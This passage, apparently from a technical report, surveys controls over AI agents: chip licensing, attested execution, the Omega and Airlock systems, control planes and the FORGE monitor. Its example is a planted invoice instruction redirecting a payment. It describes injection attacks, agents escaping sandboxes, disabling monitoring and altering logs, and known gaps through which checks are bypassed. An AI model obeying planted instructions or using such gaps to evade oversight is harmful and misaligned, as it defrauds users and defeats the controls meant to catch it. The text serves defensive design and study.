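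Deciding who has authority over the licences is even harder. The employer doesn't own the AI company's chips and would have no say over their licences. Governments have authority over exports, but other countries may not accept it. When the Chip Security Act moved towards inclusion in the defence bill, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy told Chow that the US should stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. A licence that let the US government switch off chips in other countries would presumably meet far more resistance than a location check.

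### Stopping a whole data centre

Chip-level control works best when nobody needs to tell good actions from bad ones. Suppose thieves copy an advanced model and use it to run thousands of hacking agents from a data centre abroad. The model's developer has no sensor or login there, and the local authorities refuse to help. If the chips need a new licence every week, the licensing authority can stop issuing licences. Within a week the chips would stop running the model that directs the agents, whatever software the agents used.

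None of the kernel systems could do this without the data centre's cooperation. The stop would also end all other work on those chips, which is acceptable if all of it is criminal but not if the agents share a large cloud with thousands of legitimate customers. Such a mechanism matters when the operator is hostile or has lost control. An AI company doesn't otherwise need one to shut down a model on its own servers.

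The first obstacle is that chips already sold have no licensing circuits, and nobody can add them later. Software for location checks could reach some of these chips, but it is unlikely to reach those that smugglers keep offline. Thieves who could choose their hardware would pick older chips as long as those were fast enough.

AI agents might not need advanced chips. A model with 8 billion active parameters would use 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations to process a million tokens. A laptop whose graphics processor performs 10¹³ operations per second could do that in about half an hour at full speed, though it would take longer in practice. Such a model is less capable than larger ones, but it may be good enough to search files for passwords or send fraudulent invoices. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that smaller models will become more valuable as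 people adapt them to specific tasks, and concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented".

More efficient algorithms can also weaken training thresholds, and Ansari lists them among the main threats to compute governance. A developer who can get the same capability from fewer operations may stay below a fixed limit. Developers might also avoid the limit by training a model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation) or by splitting a training run between places that report separately. The EU's threshold is fixed, while the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ operations. This would keep up with the largest training runs, but it would exempt more of the models that owe their abilities to better algorithms.

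## What attested execution proves about an agent

The controls in the previous section deal mainly with how much a chip computes. Many server processors can also produce signed evidence of which software they have loaded. In the bearings order, the employer can't install a sensor on the supplier's machine, but it could ask for this evidence before sending anything confidential.

The evidence would be worth little if the machine's administrators could change the software right afterwards. Attestation therefore normally comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the machine that the processor protects from everything else running there. For agents, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, which Grimlock uses for its guards. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

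### From measurement to released secret

Suppose the supplier runs its agent in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor, and the employer wants to check it before sending its customers' delivery addresses. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe how Intel's technology produces the evidence. Combined with the key exchange that Bodea and colleagues designed for Omega, their system for agents in the cloud, the check would go as follows:

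1. The supplier's host creates the virtual machine. A trusted part of the platform, the TDX module, calculates a hash of what is loaded, called the measurement.
2. The employer sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
3. The virtual machine creates a pair of encryption keys. It asks for a report that includes the challenge and a hash of its public key. The report also contains the measurements of the virtual machine and of the TDX module, and the processor adds a code that would reveal any alteration.
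4. The report passes through the host, which may be hostile, to a small protected program called the quoting enclave. This program checks the code and signs the report with a key that Intel has certified.
5. The employer checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates back to Intel. It also checks the challenge and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
6. If everything matches, the employer uses the virtual machine's public key to set up encryption and sends the addresses. Only software inside the virtual machine can decrypt them.

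The challenge stops the supplier from presenting a report that it saved before changing the software. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the signing key derives from a secret in the processor, and that the manufacturer vouches for the key because it knows the key or the secret. The employer therefore has to trust Intel, but not the people who administer the supplier's host.

Step 5 works only if the employer knows which measurement to expect, because the measurement is just a long number. The employer could calculate it if the supplier's software were public, but a supplier would probably keep its agent private and update it often. Chantasantitam and colleagues have the verifier get reference values from a trusted authority. For the bearings order, that authority might be an auditor who has examined the agent's code. The employer would then depend on the auditor's judgement as well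 as Intel's signature.

PAL\*M also attests to particular operations by measuring the model, the inputs and the outputs, so a report can show that a certain model produced a certain answer without revealing the model. This attestation slowed common operations by less than 11 percent. The employer could use such a report to confirm that an approved model wrote the invoice, but that model could still have copied a false account number from a document.

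### Adding the GPU, and what it costs

A confidential virtual machine protects the main processor's memory, but large models run on GPUs, which need their own protection. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can start in a confidential mode and sign a report on their firmware and settings. The virtual machine checks this report and sets up an encrypted link to the GPU. In Omega, the virtual machine then includes a hash of the GPU's report in its own report, so a remote verifier can check both together.

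In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the performance overhead of confidential computing by running the same work on a server with eight B200 GPUs, with the protection on and off.

| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Running a large model on four GPUs, adapted software | About 1.5% |
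| Running the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Running a small model on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The calculations themselves take almost no longer. Most of the extra time goes on communication, because the main processor has to encrypt every command it sends to the GPU. This raised the time per command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. One popular program for running models sends about 185 commands for each step of text generation:

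185 commands × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

A step that had taken 4.5 milliseconds therefore took 6.8, and the program produced a third less text in the same time. The remedy is to record the commands once and send them as a bundle. In a simplified test with 181 commands per step, bundling reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

Training has a higher overhead because GPUs that work together also have to encrypt the data they exchange. Software changes can't remove this part of the overhead, but using fewer GPUs per model reduces it.

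Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that benefits if the measured slowdown is small, but their method is careful and they report bad results as well as good ones. Speed no longer looks like a strong reason against running an agent's model on a confidential machine. But they didn't measure how long it takes to start or attest the machine, which matters more for agents that exist for only a few seconds.

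### What a valid report leaves open

Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains that a remote party can use TDX attestation to confirm that a virtual machine is protected by TDX and that the parts of its trusted computing base are up to date or at an expected level. The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for the protection to hold.

Both facts concern how the machine was set up. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) point out that attestation doesn't prove that an agent is honest or that the measured software remains uncompromised. If an attacker exploits a bug in the harness an hour after launch, the launch measurement stays the same. Some platforms also measure software that loads later, but an attack on a program already in memory doesn't have to load anything new.

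An agent can also go wrong while all its software works as designed. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, contrasts agents with ordinary online services, whose code determines what they do. An agent's actions depend partly on the text it reads. The supplier's agent has the same measurement whether its documents are honest or one of them contains the planted instruction.

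The data may also be out of date. Forough and colleagues warn that a host can restore an earlier snapshot of a confidential machine. The machine would then run the right software with, for example, last month's list of approved bank accounts. The employer's fresh challenge shows only that the report is new. To show that the list is current, designers have to add something else, such as a counter that only goes up.

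Attestation is more useful when the measured software includes a check on the agent. The employer then only needs to know that the check is in place and that the agent can't bypass it. Omega and Airlock both do this, but put the check in different places.

### Omega: many agents in one confidential machine

Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine works poorly when an orchestrator creates agents on demand. Bodea and colleagues found that such a machine took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 of them on one host. In a simulation with 10,000 agents, the slowest 1 percent of requests waited at least 38 seconds for an agent to become available.

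Omega puts many agents in one confidential machine and uses an AMD processor feature to divide the machine into privilege levels. Software at one level can't reach the memory of a more privileged level unless that level permits it.

- **Level 0** contains a small monitor that measures the other software as it loads and sets the boundaries between levels.
- **Level 1** contains the software that starts agents, checks their actions and keeps the log.
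- **Level 2** contains the agents and the service that runs the model.

All the agents run at level 2, so the privilege levels don't separate them from one another. Omega gives each agent its own area of memory, much as an operating system does for ordinary programs. Agents have no direct access to the network, so they must go through the software at level 1 to call a tool or contact another agent.

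That software reads the request and compares it with a policy before passing it on. A policy can name the permitted servers and functions, restrict the values an agent may supply, limit the number of calls, or require the user's approval. If the employer ran the orchestrator in Omega, its policy could allow only payments of up to €5,000 to listed accounts, which would block the payment to the attacker's account.

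Unlike the kernel monitors on the laptop, Omega receives the call before encryption, so it can read the account number. The employer still has to supply the right list, and a supplier that had really changed banks would have to wait for someone to update the list.

Omega returns each result with the relevant part of its log and a signed report on the agent, model, policy and input used to produce it. Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to show that a valid report guarantees the result came from a genuine copy of Omega, provided the hardware's attestation works.

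The tests of the policies used five kinds of planted instruction. One was for the agent to add 1,000 to the amount of any money transfer, and another was for it to email the user's access keys to a stranger. Each kind succeeded in at least 90 percent of attempts without a policy and in none with one. The changed transfers count as prevented because Omega asked the user to confirm them, so that defence depends on the user noticing the wrong amount.

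The perfect score also reflects how the team designed the test, since they wrote a suitable policy for each kind of attack. The more informative result is how often agents still made the correct tool call:

| Model | No attack | Planted instruction, no policy | Planted instruction, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

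The policy helped a little because an agent that received an error could try something else. ActPlane's tests on the laptop had also shown that explaining a refusal helped. But the smallest model still completed its task in only about a quarter of cases, so the attacker could usually prevent that even when the attack achieved nothing else.

Omega started an agent in about a tenth of a second and used less than a tenth of the memory that separate confidential machines needed. Checking a policy took 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for a typical call to the model. Each agent turn took 36 percent longer on average than in ordinary containers with an unprotected GPU.

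Attestation took longer than any of these steps. Omega needed 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent's software. It can reuse these results, and attesting each new input and output then takes about 0.2 seconds. Reusing them depends on the earlier measurements still being accurate, the same concern Saltzer and Schroeder raised about remembered checks.

The prototype also did not yet include the privilege levels, the most important part of the design, and Bodea and colleagues tested it without the measured startup. The tests therefore show that the policies can stop bad tool calls, but not that a hijacked agent would be unable to reach and disable the software that applies them. The team estimated that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03 percent to the running time.

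### Airlock: a second machine for the checks

Abdollahi and colleagues, at Imperial College London and Microsoft, assume that the agent will break out of its sandbox and take over the kernel of its own virtual machine. They cite cases of agents escaping from containers and virtual machines, and of agents disabling monitoring or altering logs. An agent that controls the kernel could compromise any check running in the same virtual machine.

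Airlock uses two confidential machines. One contains the agent and its tools. The other contains a version of OpenShell's policy checker, along with the user's credentials and the log. The agent's machine has no usable network connection or disk of its own, only two virtual devices, one for messages and one for files, and the second machine operates both. Modified firmware beneath the two machines prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with anything else.

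When the agent opens a secure web connection, the request passes through these steps:

1. Software in the agent's machine forwards the request to the second machine, through memory that the host can't read.
2. The policy checker compares the destination and the type of request with the user's rules.
3. If the rules allow the connection, the second machine writes a record to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. It waits for a receipt.
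4. The second machine opens the connection. The agent has only a fake credential, which the checker replaces with the real one in approved requests.

An agent that controls its own kernel can send false requests, but it still has to send them to the checker. If it reached the network by another route, it wouldn't have the credentials. Even an attacker who took over the second machine couldn't erase the entries already in the ledger.

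This comes closer to Anderson's first two requirements than the laptop's kernel monitors do, because taking over the agent's kernel no longer defeats the check. It doesn't meet the third, because the trusted part includes the firmware and a complete second Linux kernel, which is far larger than the system Anderson considered too big to analyse.

The extra machine slows the agent's communication when messages are large, but not when they are very short. Very short messages made the round trip in 31 microseconds, compared with 35 between two programs in a single machine. Messages of 256 kilobytes took 375 microseconds instead of 172. In sustained transfers, the connection carried 51 to 70 percent less data per second. Most file operations lost no more than 14 percent of their speed, although small writes that had to reach the disk immediately took two and a half times as long.

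Real tasks slowed much less, because the agent spent over 70 percent of its time waiting for the model. Across twelve tasks, the average time rose 7 percent, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The ledger added another 4 percent, mainly because each new secure connection had to wait about a quarter of a second for its receipt.

These figures are approximate. Airlock relies on Arm's confidential computing design, CCA, but no commercial processor with CCA was available to the researchers, so they used a small development board that imitates CCA in software. They expect Airlock to work better on real hardware. Moving it to Intel's or AMD's processors would need those companies' help.

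Airlock's designers exclude the misuse of authorised remote services, and they don't claim that an agent's outputs are correct. For the bearings order, this is Airlock's most important limit. The bank would be on the employer's list of permitted destinations, because the agent has to pay suppliers. A payment to the attacker's account would go to the same server in the same way as a proper one, so Airlock would let it through and record the connection accurately.

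Omega's rules about account numbers would fill this gap, and Abdollahi and colleagues say that Airlock can be combined with policies on tool calls. Airlock would then protect the check from the agent, and the policy would supply the information needed for the check. This combination seems better than either system alone, though nobody has yet built and tested it.

Airlock can also give other companies evidence about an agent's limits. In Abdollahi and colleagues' example, a booking website checks whether a request comes from an agent confined under a known policy. The website wouldn't have to know how the agent works or trust the agent's owner to describe the rules accurately.

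### Why trust does not pass along a chain

So far, one party has checked one machine. Suppose the supplier's agent hands the delivery to a transport company's agent, which needs the customers' addresses. The employer has checked the supplier's agent, and the supplier's agent has checked the transport company's. Forough and colleagues explain that these two checks together don't yet give the employer a reason to trust the transport company, and that no current trusted execution environment combines them on its own.

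Whether the reports are sufficient together depends partly on what each one shows. The supplier may need to know only that the transport company has a genuine processor with the latest updates, while the employer may also require software that deletes the addresses after delivery. The supplier's check would then be correct but would not cover the employer's software requirement.

It also depends on what the employer has delegated. Permission to use the addresses doesn't necessarily include permission to pass them on, and the employer may not have authorised the supplier to approve other companies on its behalf. The supplier's check may be several hours old by the time the employer relies on it, and Intel might have withdrawn its approval of the transport company's processor since then.

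The employer could avoid the problem by checking the transport company directly. The supplier would have to disclose which transport company it uses, and that company would have to answer challenges from an employer it has no contract with. The employer would also need the expected measurements for the transport company's software. This might be manageable for one transport company, but not for an agent that hires a different one every day.

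The employer can also examine how the supplier's software decides whom to trust. If the measured software hands over addresses only after checking for everything the employer requires, the employer has good reason to rely on its decisions. That reason disappears if someone compromises the software after launch, and each further company in the chain adds another program that could be compromised.

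The problem is easier on a single machine. Airlock builds on MICA, an earlier system that lets a verifier check a group of connected virtual machines together, including the channels they may use. This works because the same firmware measures all the virtual machines and controls the connections between them. Machines at different companies have no such firmware in common, so the difficulty is again the lack of a shared lowest layer.

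In their survey, Forough and colleagues describe partial solutions. Omega's messages can carry an agent's attested identity, so the receiver can identify the software that sent them, and a system called BlockA2A adds a shared ledger of each agent's actions. They found no complete method that covers the software's integrity, the origin of data, the age of each check, withdrawn approvals and the limits of delegation. MCP and A2A, the main protocols agents use to call tools and each other, don't include attestation.

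### When the owner of the machine is the party being checked

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed an attack called *TEE.fail*. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that the attacker needs physical access to attach a device that records traffic between a server's processor and memory. The parts cost less than $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they extracted keys that in some cases included attestation keys from fully updated machines.

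Someone with such a key can sign a report for software that no protected machine has loaded. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a forged Intel report that contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the confidential virtual machine.

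Intel and AMD both published advisories but said their products aren't meant to withstand attacks that require physical access. According to the forum post, AMD plans no firmware update, and Intel's processors can't be fixed through microcode, their lowest level of updatable instructions. Sakurai agrees that a proper fix needs new hardware and thinks it unrealistic to wait for it. Omega, Airlock and PAL\*M also exclude physical attacks.

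The exclusion is reasonable when a customer rents a machine from a large cloud company, because an attacker would have to get into a guarded building and tamper with a server unnoticed. It is much less reasonable when the supplier keeps the server in its own office, because the supplier being checked then has physical access to the server. An attacker who steals a key in one successful attack can also use it to sign many false reports until the manufacturer withdraws its approval.

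A bearings supplier probably wouldn't go to this trouble to deceive one customer. A foreign AI company would have a much stronger incentive to deceive a government that wants to check whether the company is running agreed safeguards, and it could easily afford the $1,000. Chip location checks, which also rely on a secret key in the chip, have a similar weakness.

One response is to attest who manages a machine as well as what it runs. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor design, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identity number of each processor it controls. The verifier checks that this number matches the one the manufacturer's certificates link to the report. A report forged with a key stolen from a machine elsewhere would be linked to a different number, so it would fail the check. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. The organisation can also cancel a certificate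 without waiting for the manufacturer.

Chipmakers have their own ways to show who owns or runs a machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. AMD issues keys that tie an attestation report to a particular cloud company, but Sakurai notes that AMD intends them only for cloud companies. TEE Anchor works across several makes of processor.

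None of these certificates can show that the owner is honest. If the supplier signs the certificates for its own servers, the employer learns only that the supplier vouches for itself. The certificate is more useful if the supplier rents its servers from a cloud company that has no stake in the order. The employer then has to trust the cloud company to guard the building, but doesn't have to trust the supplier. This falls short of the original promise of confidential computing, which was to reduce the need to trust whoever runs the machine.

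### Keys that are hard to replace

Attestation also depends on signature methods that may fail while the chips are still in use. TDX and SEV-SNP reports are both signed with ECDSA, which a powerful enough quantum computer could break. The US already has standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such computers.

Someone who broke a chipmaker's signature method could forge reports without physical access to a machine. This would be far worse than TEE.fail, because the ownership certificates might also fail if they used the same method.

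A website can replace a broken cryptographic method by installing new software and a new certificate, but a processor is harder to fix. Sakurai mentions that attestation keys change with security updates, so manufacturers can renew part of the system, but the new keys still derive from a secret that stays in the chip. An update also can't replace a method built into the circuits. If the processor uses the broken method to verify updates, an attacker could forge those too.

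Intel (2026) devotes a chapter of its annual security report to preparing for post-quantum cryptography. Newer processors won't help a company whose partners still use older ones, because the company would have to either accept signatures it no longer trusted or reject every older machine at once.

### The five tests and the false invoice

Attested execution handles authority unusually well because the employer doesn't need any right to control the supplier's machine. It only decides whether to send its own data there. The supplier can refuse to provide a report, and the employer can refuse to do business. Neither has to install anything belonging to the other, but they must agree on which software is acceptable.

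The first check also comes in time, because the employer makes it before sending any addresses. If a later check fails, the employer can't take back the addresses it has already sent, but it could limit the damage by sending a few at a time and asking for a new report before each batch.

Attested execution covers only machines that have suitable processors and whose owners agree to take part. The bank probably wouldn't give every customer's agent a report on its payment system. Within one machine, a design like Airlock's covers network and file access well, and it strongly resists tampering as long as nobody untrustworthy can open the machine's case.

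Software running inside the protected machine can read an invoice, just as Omega's policy check reads tool calls. Software running outside it can't, including the cloud company's own security tools. Encryption protects an agent's memory from dishonest administrators by hiding it from all administrators, so an honest one can't find out that the agent is attacking somebody.

An attestation report from the employer's side would be more useful against the false invoice than one from the supplier's. The bank could accept payment orders only from an orchestrator whose attested policy compares account numbers with an approved list. At present, the bank receives valid credentials but no evidence of what the employer's software checked before using them.

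## Control planes and gateways that span vendors

Even if its bank doesn't yet accept attestation reports, the employer can check a payment order before the order leaves the company. It does this by sending its agents' calls through a gateway, a server that can refuse them. The gateway usually works with a control plane, a service that registers agents, sets their permissions and can suspend them. The control plane runs apart from the machines where the agents work, so one control plane can manage agents in several clouds.

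An agent needs a kernel to run, but it can often run without a gateway, because its calls pass through one only if somebody has configured the agent, its tools or the network to send them there.

### A payment order from registration to revocation

Suppose the employer has put its orchestrator under a control plane. When the orchestrator tries to pay the bearings invoice, the order depends on six parts:

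1. Registration. Before the orchestrator starts work, an administrator enters it in a registry, with its owner, the platform it runs on and the tools it may use.
2. Identity. The control plane gives the orchestrator a cryptographic key of its own, so that other systems can distinguish it from the employee and from other agents.
3. Permission token. When the employee asks for bearings, a server issues a signed token that lists what the orchestrator may do, on whose behalf and until when. Here it permits one payment of up to €5,000.
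4. Gateway. The orchestrator calls the payment tool with the token, the account number and the amount of €4,800. The gateway checks the token's signature, limits and expiry time, and compares the call with the employer's policy. If everything is in order, it adds the bank credentials, which the orchestrator never holds, and forwards the call.
5. Log. The gateway records the call, the agent, the employee and its decision.
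6. Revocation. If the agent misbehaves, an administrator cancels its identity and tokens, and the gateway refuses its next call.

The first three parts cannot detect anything wrong with the payment to the attacker's account, because the orchestrator is registered, its key is genuine and the amount is within the token's limit. Only the gateway can stop the payment, and only if the employer's policy requires it to check the account number against a list.

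Revocation can also be slower than it appears. Many systems check a token's signature and expiry time without asking the issuer whether it is still valid. This saves a message on every call, but a cancelled token keeps working until it expires. The employer can make its own gateway check for cancellations on every call, but it can't make the supplier do the same.

Separate identities are still a clear improvement on the broad service accounts that Guda and colleagues found in consumer credit. CrowdStrike told SiliconANGLE in September 2026 that its identity service gives each agent a unique identity and grants access only for the length of a task. An agent therefore never has more privileges than the person who started it. CrowdStrike added that such identities could keep a swarm of agents, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, from working together to use systems without permission. That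 seems optimistic, because an identity service limits only the access it grants, and an agent can also get access by stealing a credential or exploiting a flaw.

### Standards for agent identity

Much of this machinery already exists, because companies have long given identities and permissions to ordinary software. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents. The paper names these candidates:

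| Standard | What it could do for an agent |
|---|---|
| SCIM | Create, update and remove its identity across several systems |
| SPIFFE, with its software SPIRE | Give the running program a cryptographic identity |
| OpenID Connect | Pass on who has logged in and what they have agreed to |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issue and protect its permission tokens |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decide what it may do, with rules that can change after an event |
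| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Let it find and call tools in a standard way, with OAuth for permission |

Much remains unsettled, and in the paper NIST asked industry whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to grant an agent the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. It also asked about agents that combine several pieces of data, because the result may be more sensitive than any single piece, and somebody has to work out whether the user may read it.

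NIST limited the first project to agents inside a company, where the company has more control over the agents and the systems they use. The project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. It would therefore cover the employer's orchestrator, but not how the employer should treat an unfamiliar supplier's agent.

The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk by one of the paper's authors. The talk, on 10 November, was to explain how the responses had shaped the demonstration project. The summary still described that project as planned, nine months after the paper came out.

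### What Agent 365 can do in other companies' clouds

Vendors have moved faster. In May 2026, Microsoft put its control plane, Agent 365, on general sale for $15 per user per month. It covers both agents that act for a user and agents with their own credentials. Its registry sync feature, then in preview, imports records of agents from two competitors' platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

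An entry in a registry doesn't necessarily give its owner any power over the agent. Listing an agent, changing its permissions and stopping it during a task are separate abilities, and in May 2026 Agent 365 had them to very different degrees:

| Where the agent runs | Listing it | Changing its permissions | Stopping it during a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's agent platforms | Yes | Yes, through Microsoft's access controls | Administrators can block the agent, and Microsoft Defender can refuse its call to a tool server |
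| Amazon's or Google's platform | Yes, in preview | Through Amazon's or Google's own access system | Planned, and dependent on the other platform |
| An employee's Windows PC | OpenClaw first, other agents later | Limits on OpenClaw due in preview in June | Blocking of coding agents due in preview in June |
| The supplier's or the bank's systems | No | No | No |

To sync registries, an administrator gives consent and connects the company's Amazon or Google account. Agent 365 then copies in the agents and their descriptions. Amazon and Google still hold the original records, and their own access systems still determine what each agent may do in their clouds. An administrator who sees in Agent 365 that an agent has too many permissions may therefore have to remove them in Amazon's or Google's console.

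Microsoft said in May that administrators would "soon" be able to start, stop and delete the imported agents. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Outlines Security, Governance, and Interoperability Features Coming to Agent 365*, reports that deletion comes first, and only where the partner's platform supports it. Deletion is a crude way to stop an agent, since investigators may need its settings afterwards. It also may not end a task already running, depending on how Amazon or Google carries out the command.

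Microsoft's controls go further for agents on its own platforms. Administrators can review an agent's data access before publishing the agent, and can later block it, delete it or assign it a new owner. Smith gives the example of an agent that misuses its permission to reach an email server. Defender can block that call and alert the security team. Microsoft can enforce controls during a task in this way because the call passes through its software.

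On employees' PCs, Agent 365 relies on Defender and Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. They look for agents that staff have installed themselves, such as OpenClaw, and can block the common ways of running them. Microsoft also planned to show each agent's device, tool servers and identities, and the cloud resources those identities can reach. A security team could use this to estimate how much damage a hijacked agent might do.

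Several software companies, including Zendesk and Egnyte, have prepared their agents to be managed through Agent 365. If the bearings supplier bought such an agent, it could manage the agent in its own copy of the service. The employer could not manage that agent, even if it also used Agent 365, because each company's control plane applies only to that company's agents.

### FORGE: a reference monitor for tool calls

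A checkpoint that judges each call alone would approve many harmful sequences of calls. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary to its user. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The agent then reads a confidential file and tries to send an email. Reading files and sending emails are both normal parts of its job.

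The FORGE monitor keeps an event graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point with an arrow to every later event it may have influenced. In the example, the vendor's document and the confidential file both have arrows to the email.

The policy is written in Datalog, a language for querying databases. One rule is enough to refuse the email:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

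Under this rule, FORGE refuses an action *a* if it sends something outside, untrusted input may have influenced it, and it may carry sensitive data. Further rules define the last two conditions. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so the taint label spreads through any number of steps. The label for secrets spreads in the same way.

When the agent makes a call, FORGE works as follows:

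1. It suspends the call and identifies the message that led to it.
2. It waits until the event graph includes everything that message depends on.
3. It collects facts about the call, the identity behind it and the earlier events.
4. It evaluates the policy. A denial blocks the call even if another rule allows it. If no rule applies, FORGE uses a default that the operator has chosen.
5. It releases the call, or blocks it and explains the refusal to the agent.

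Datalog suits this job because a query on a finite set of facts always ends and gives the same answer. In the customer-service tests, half of FORGE's decisions took less than a millisecond. FORGE also has a small advantage over ordinary logs when several agents work at once, because the graph records which events could have influenced a call, while a log shows only which ones came earlier.

Palumbo and colleagues compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that also had FORGE:

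| Measurement | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that sent out a top-secret file, in five trials | 5 | 0 |
| Unauthorised accesses to US drug-regulator data, in 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| Attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo, a test of planted instructions | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed during an attack | 72.5% | 63.8% |
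| Airline customer-service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer-service tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The airline result is encouraging because the check made agents more successful there. One rule blocks agents from booking luggage that the customer hasn't asked for. An agent that is told why it was blocked can correct the booking and carry on, much as ActPlane's agents did on the laptop.

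On AgentDojo, FORGE's stronger policy nearly eliminated successful attacks, but the share of harmless tasks that agents completed fell by about 21 percentage points. Agents did much worse under a stricter policy based on information-flow control, completing only 33.2 percent of those tasks. Label creep probably explains part of the drop under FORGE, which treats a model's reply as depending on every message in its history.

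The added time varied by system. FORGE lengthened the median customer-service task by less than 7 percent and added about 6 percent on AgentDojo. In the drug-safety system, a team of agents took about 20 percent longer and cost 22 percent more. The test with top-secret files showed the largest slowdown, from 5.3 seconds per scenario to between 7.6 and 11.1. Some of that slowdown occurred because agents often call the model again after a refusal.

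### What the guarantee depends on

FORGE has a formal guarantee that no action goes ahead if the policy denies it, provided two conditions hold. FORGE must intercept every relevant action before it takes effect, which is Anderson's requirement of complete mediation. The facts in the event graph must also be accurate and complete, or the policy may miss an influence that matters.

Both conditions depend on where FORGE connects to the agent. It hooks into the harness at the points where the harness calls models and tools. If the agent runs a script, FORGE can check the call that starts it, but needs another hook to check what the script does next. ActPlane's tests on the laptop showed how serious this gap can be.

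The policy can also be wrong. FORGE can use a language model to turn written instructions into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues do not guarantee that the translation is correct. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the requirements. A company would have to repeat these checks whenever its purchasing policy changed.

For the bearings payment, the obvious rule is too strict. If the employer refused every payment that untrusted input had influenced, it could never pay a supplier, because every payment depends on the supplier's invoice. A narrower rule, like the list of accounts in Omega's policy, would work:

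`Deny(a) :- Payment(a), not AccountOnFile(a).`

The accounts on file would come from the finance department's records, which the orchestrator can't edit. FORGE can apply the rule because, like Omega, it reads the account number in the tool call before the call is encrypted.

Checking at this point also helps a company explain its decisions, as the consumer-credit lender in Guda and colleagues' study had to be able to do. A tool call contains the applicant's details, the agent's question and the answer it received, which are the things a regulator would ask about. A list of system calls or a count of arithmetic operations couldn't explain a decision. But each call also needs a case number that stays with it from one agent to the next, or the logs will be as hard to use as that lender's were.

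### Authority that shrinks with each delegation

A further difficulty arises when agents delegate to other agents, because a tool may receive a valid request without learning who first authorised it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes to check the whole chain of delegation. Each person or agent in the chain has a set of permissions, K, and may pass on only some of them. The last agent may do only what every set contains:

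K\* = K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

In one of Tallam's examples, a bank's agent works for a customer-service representative who is serving customer A. The representative may be able to access thousands of accounts, but customer A can authorise work only on her own. Customer B's account is outside the intersection of their permissions, so the agent can't touch it, even if someone plants an instruction to do so.

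One part of the architecture, the reasoning plane, evaluates an action against the chain and the session so far. Four other planes, for the network, identities, endpoints and data, carry out the decision with controls the company already owns. The action proceeds only if every plane involved confirms that it has done its part.

Besides allowing or refusing an action, the reasoning plane can pause, defer or change it, reduce the agent's permissions, refer the decision to a person, or reverse an effect where possible. A bank transfer can't easily be reversed, so Tallam's policy refers the decision to a person before the transfer happens.

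Tallam also ties approval to an action's effect rather than to a particular tool. Suppose a company requires approval for emails to outsiders. An agent could avoid the rule by adding an outsider to a meeting, because the calendar would send that person the details. If the rule covers every action that sends information outside the company, the invitation needs approval too.

For the bearings order, the chain would keep the orchestrator from spending more than the employee is allowed to. It wouldn't reveal the false invoice, because paying a supplier €4,800 is within everyone's authority. The request for approval might reveal it, but only if the employee noticed that the account number was new, and someone who approves dozens of payments a week could easily miss that.

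Tallam acknowledges that much remains to be shown. The architecture governs an agent's actions but not the model's output. Its main correctness properties rest on structural arguments rather than formal proofs. Tallam measured only the core of the policy engine, which reached each decision in less than ten microseconds, and describes testing the full system with live agents as the next step.

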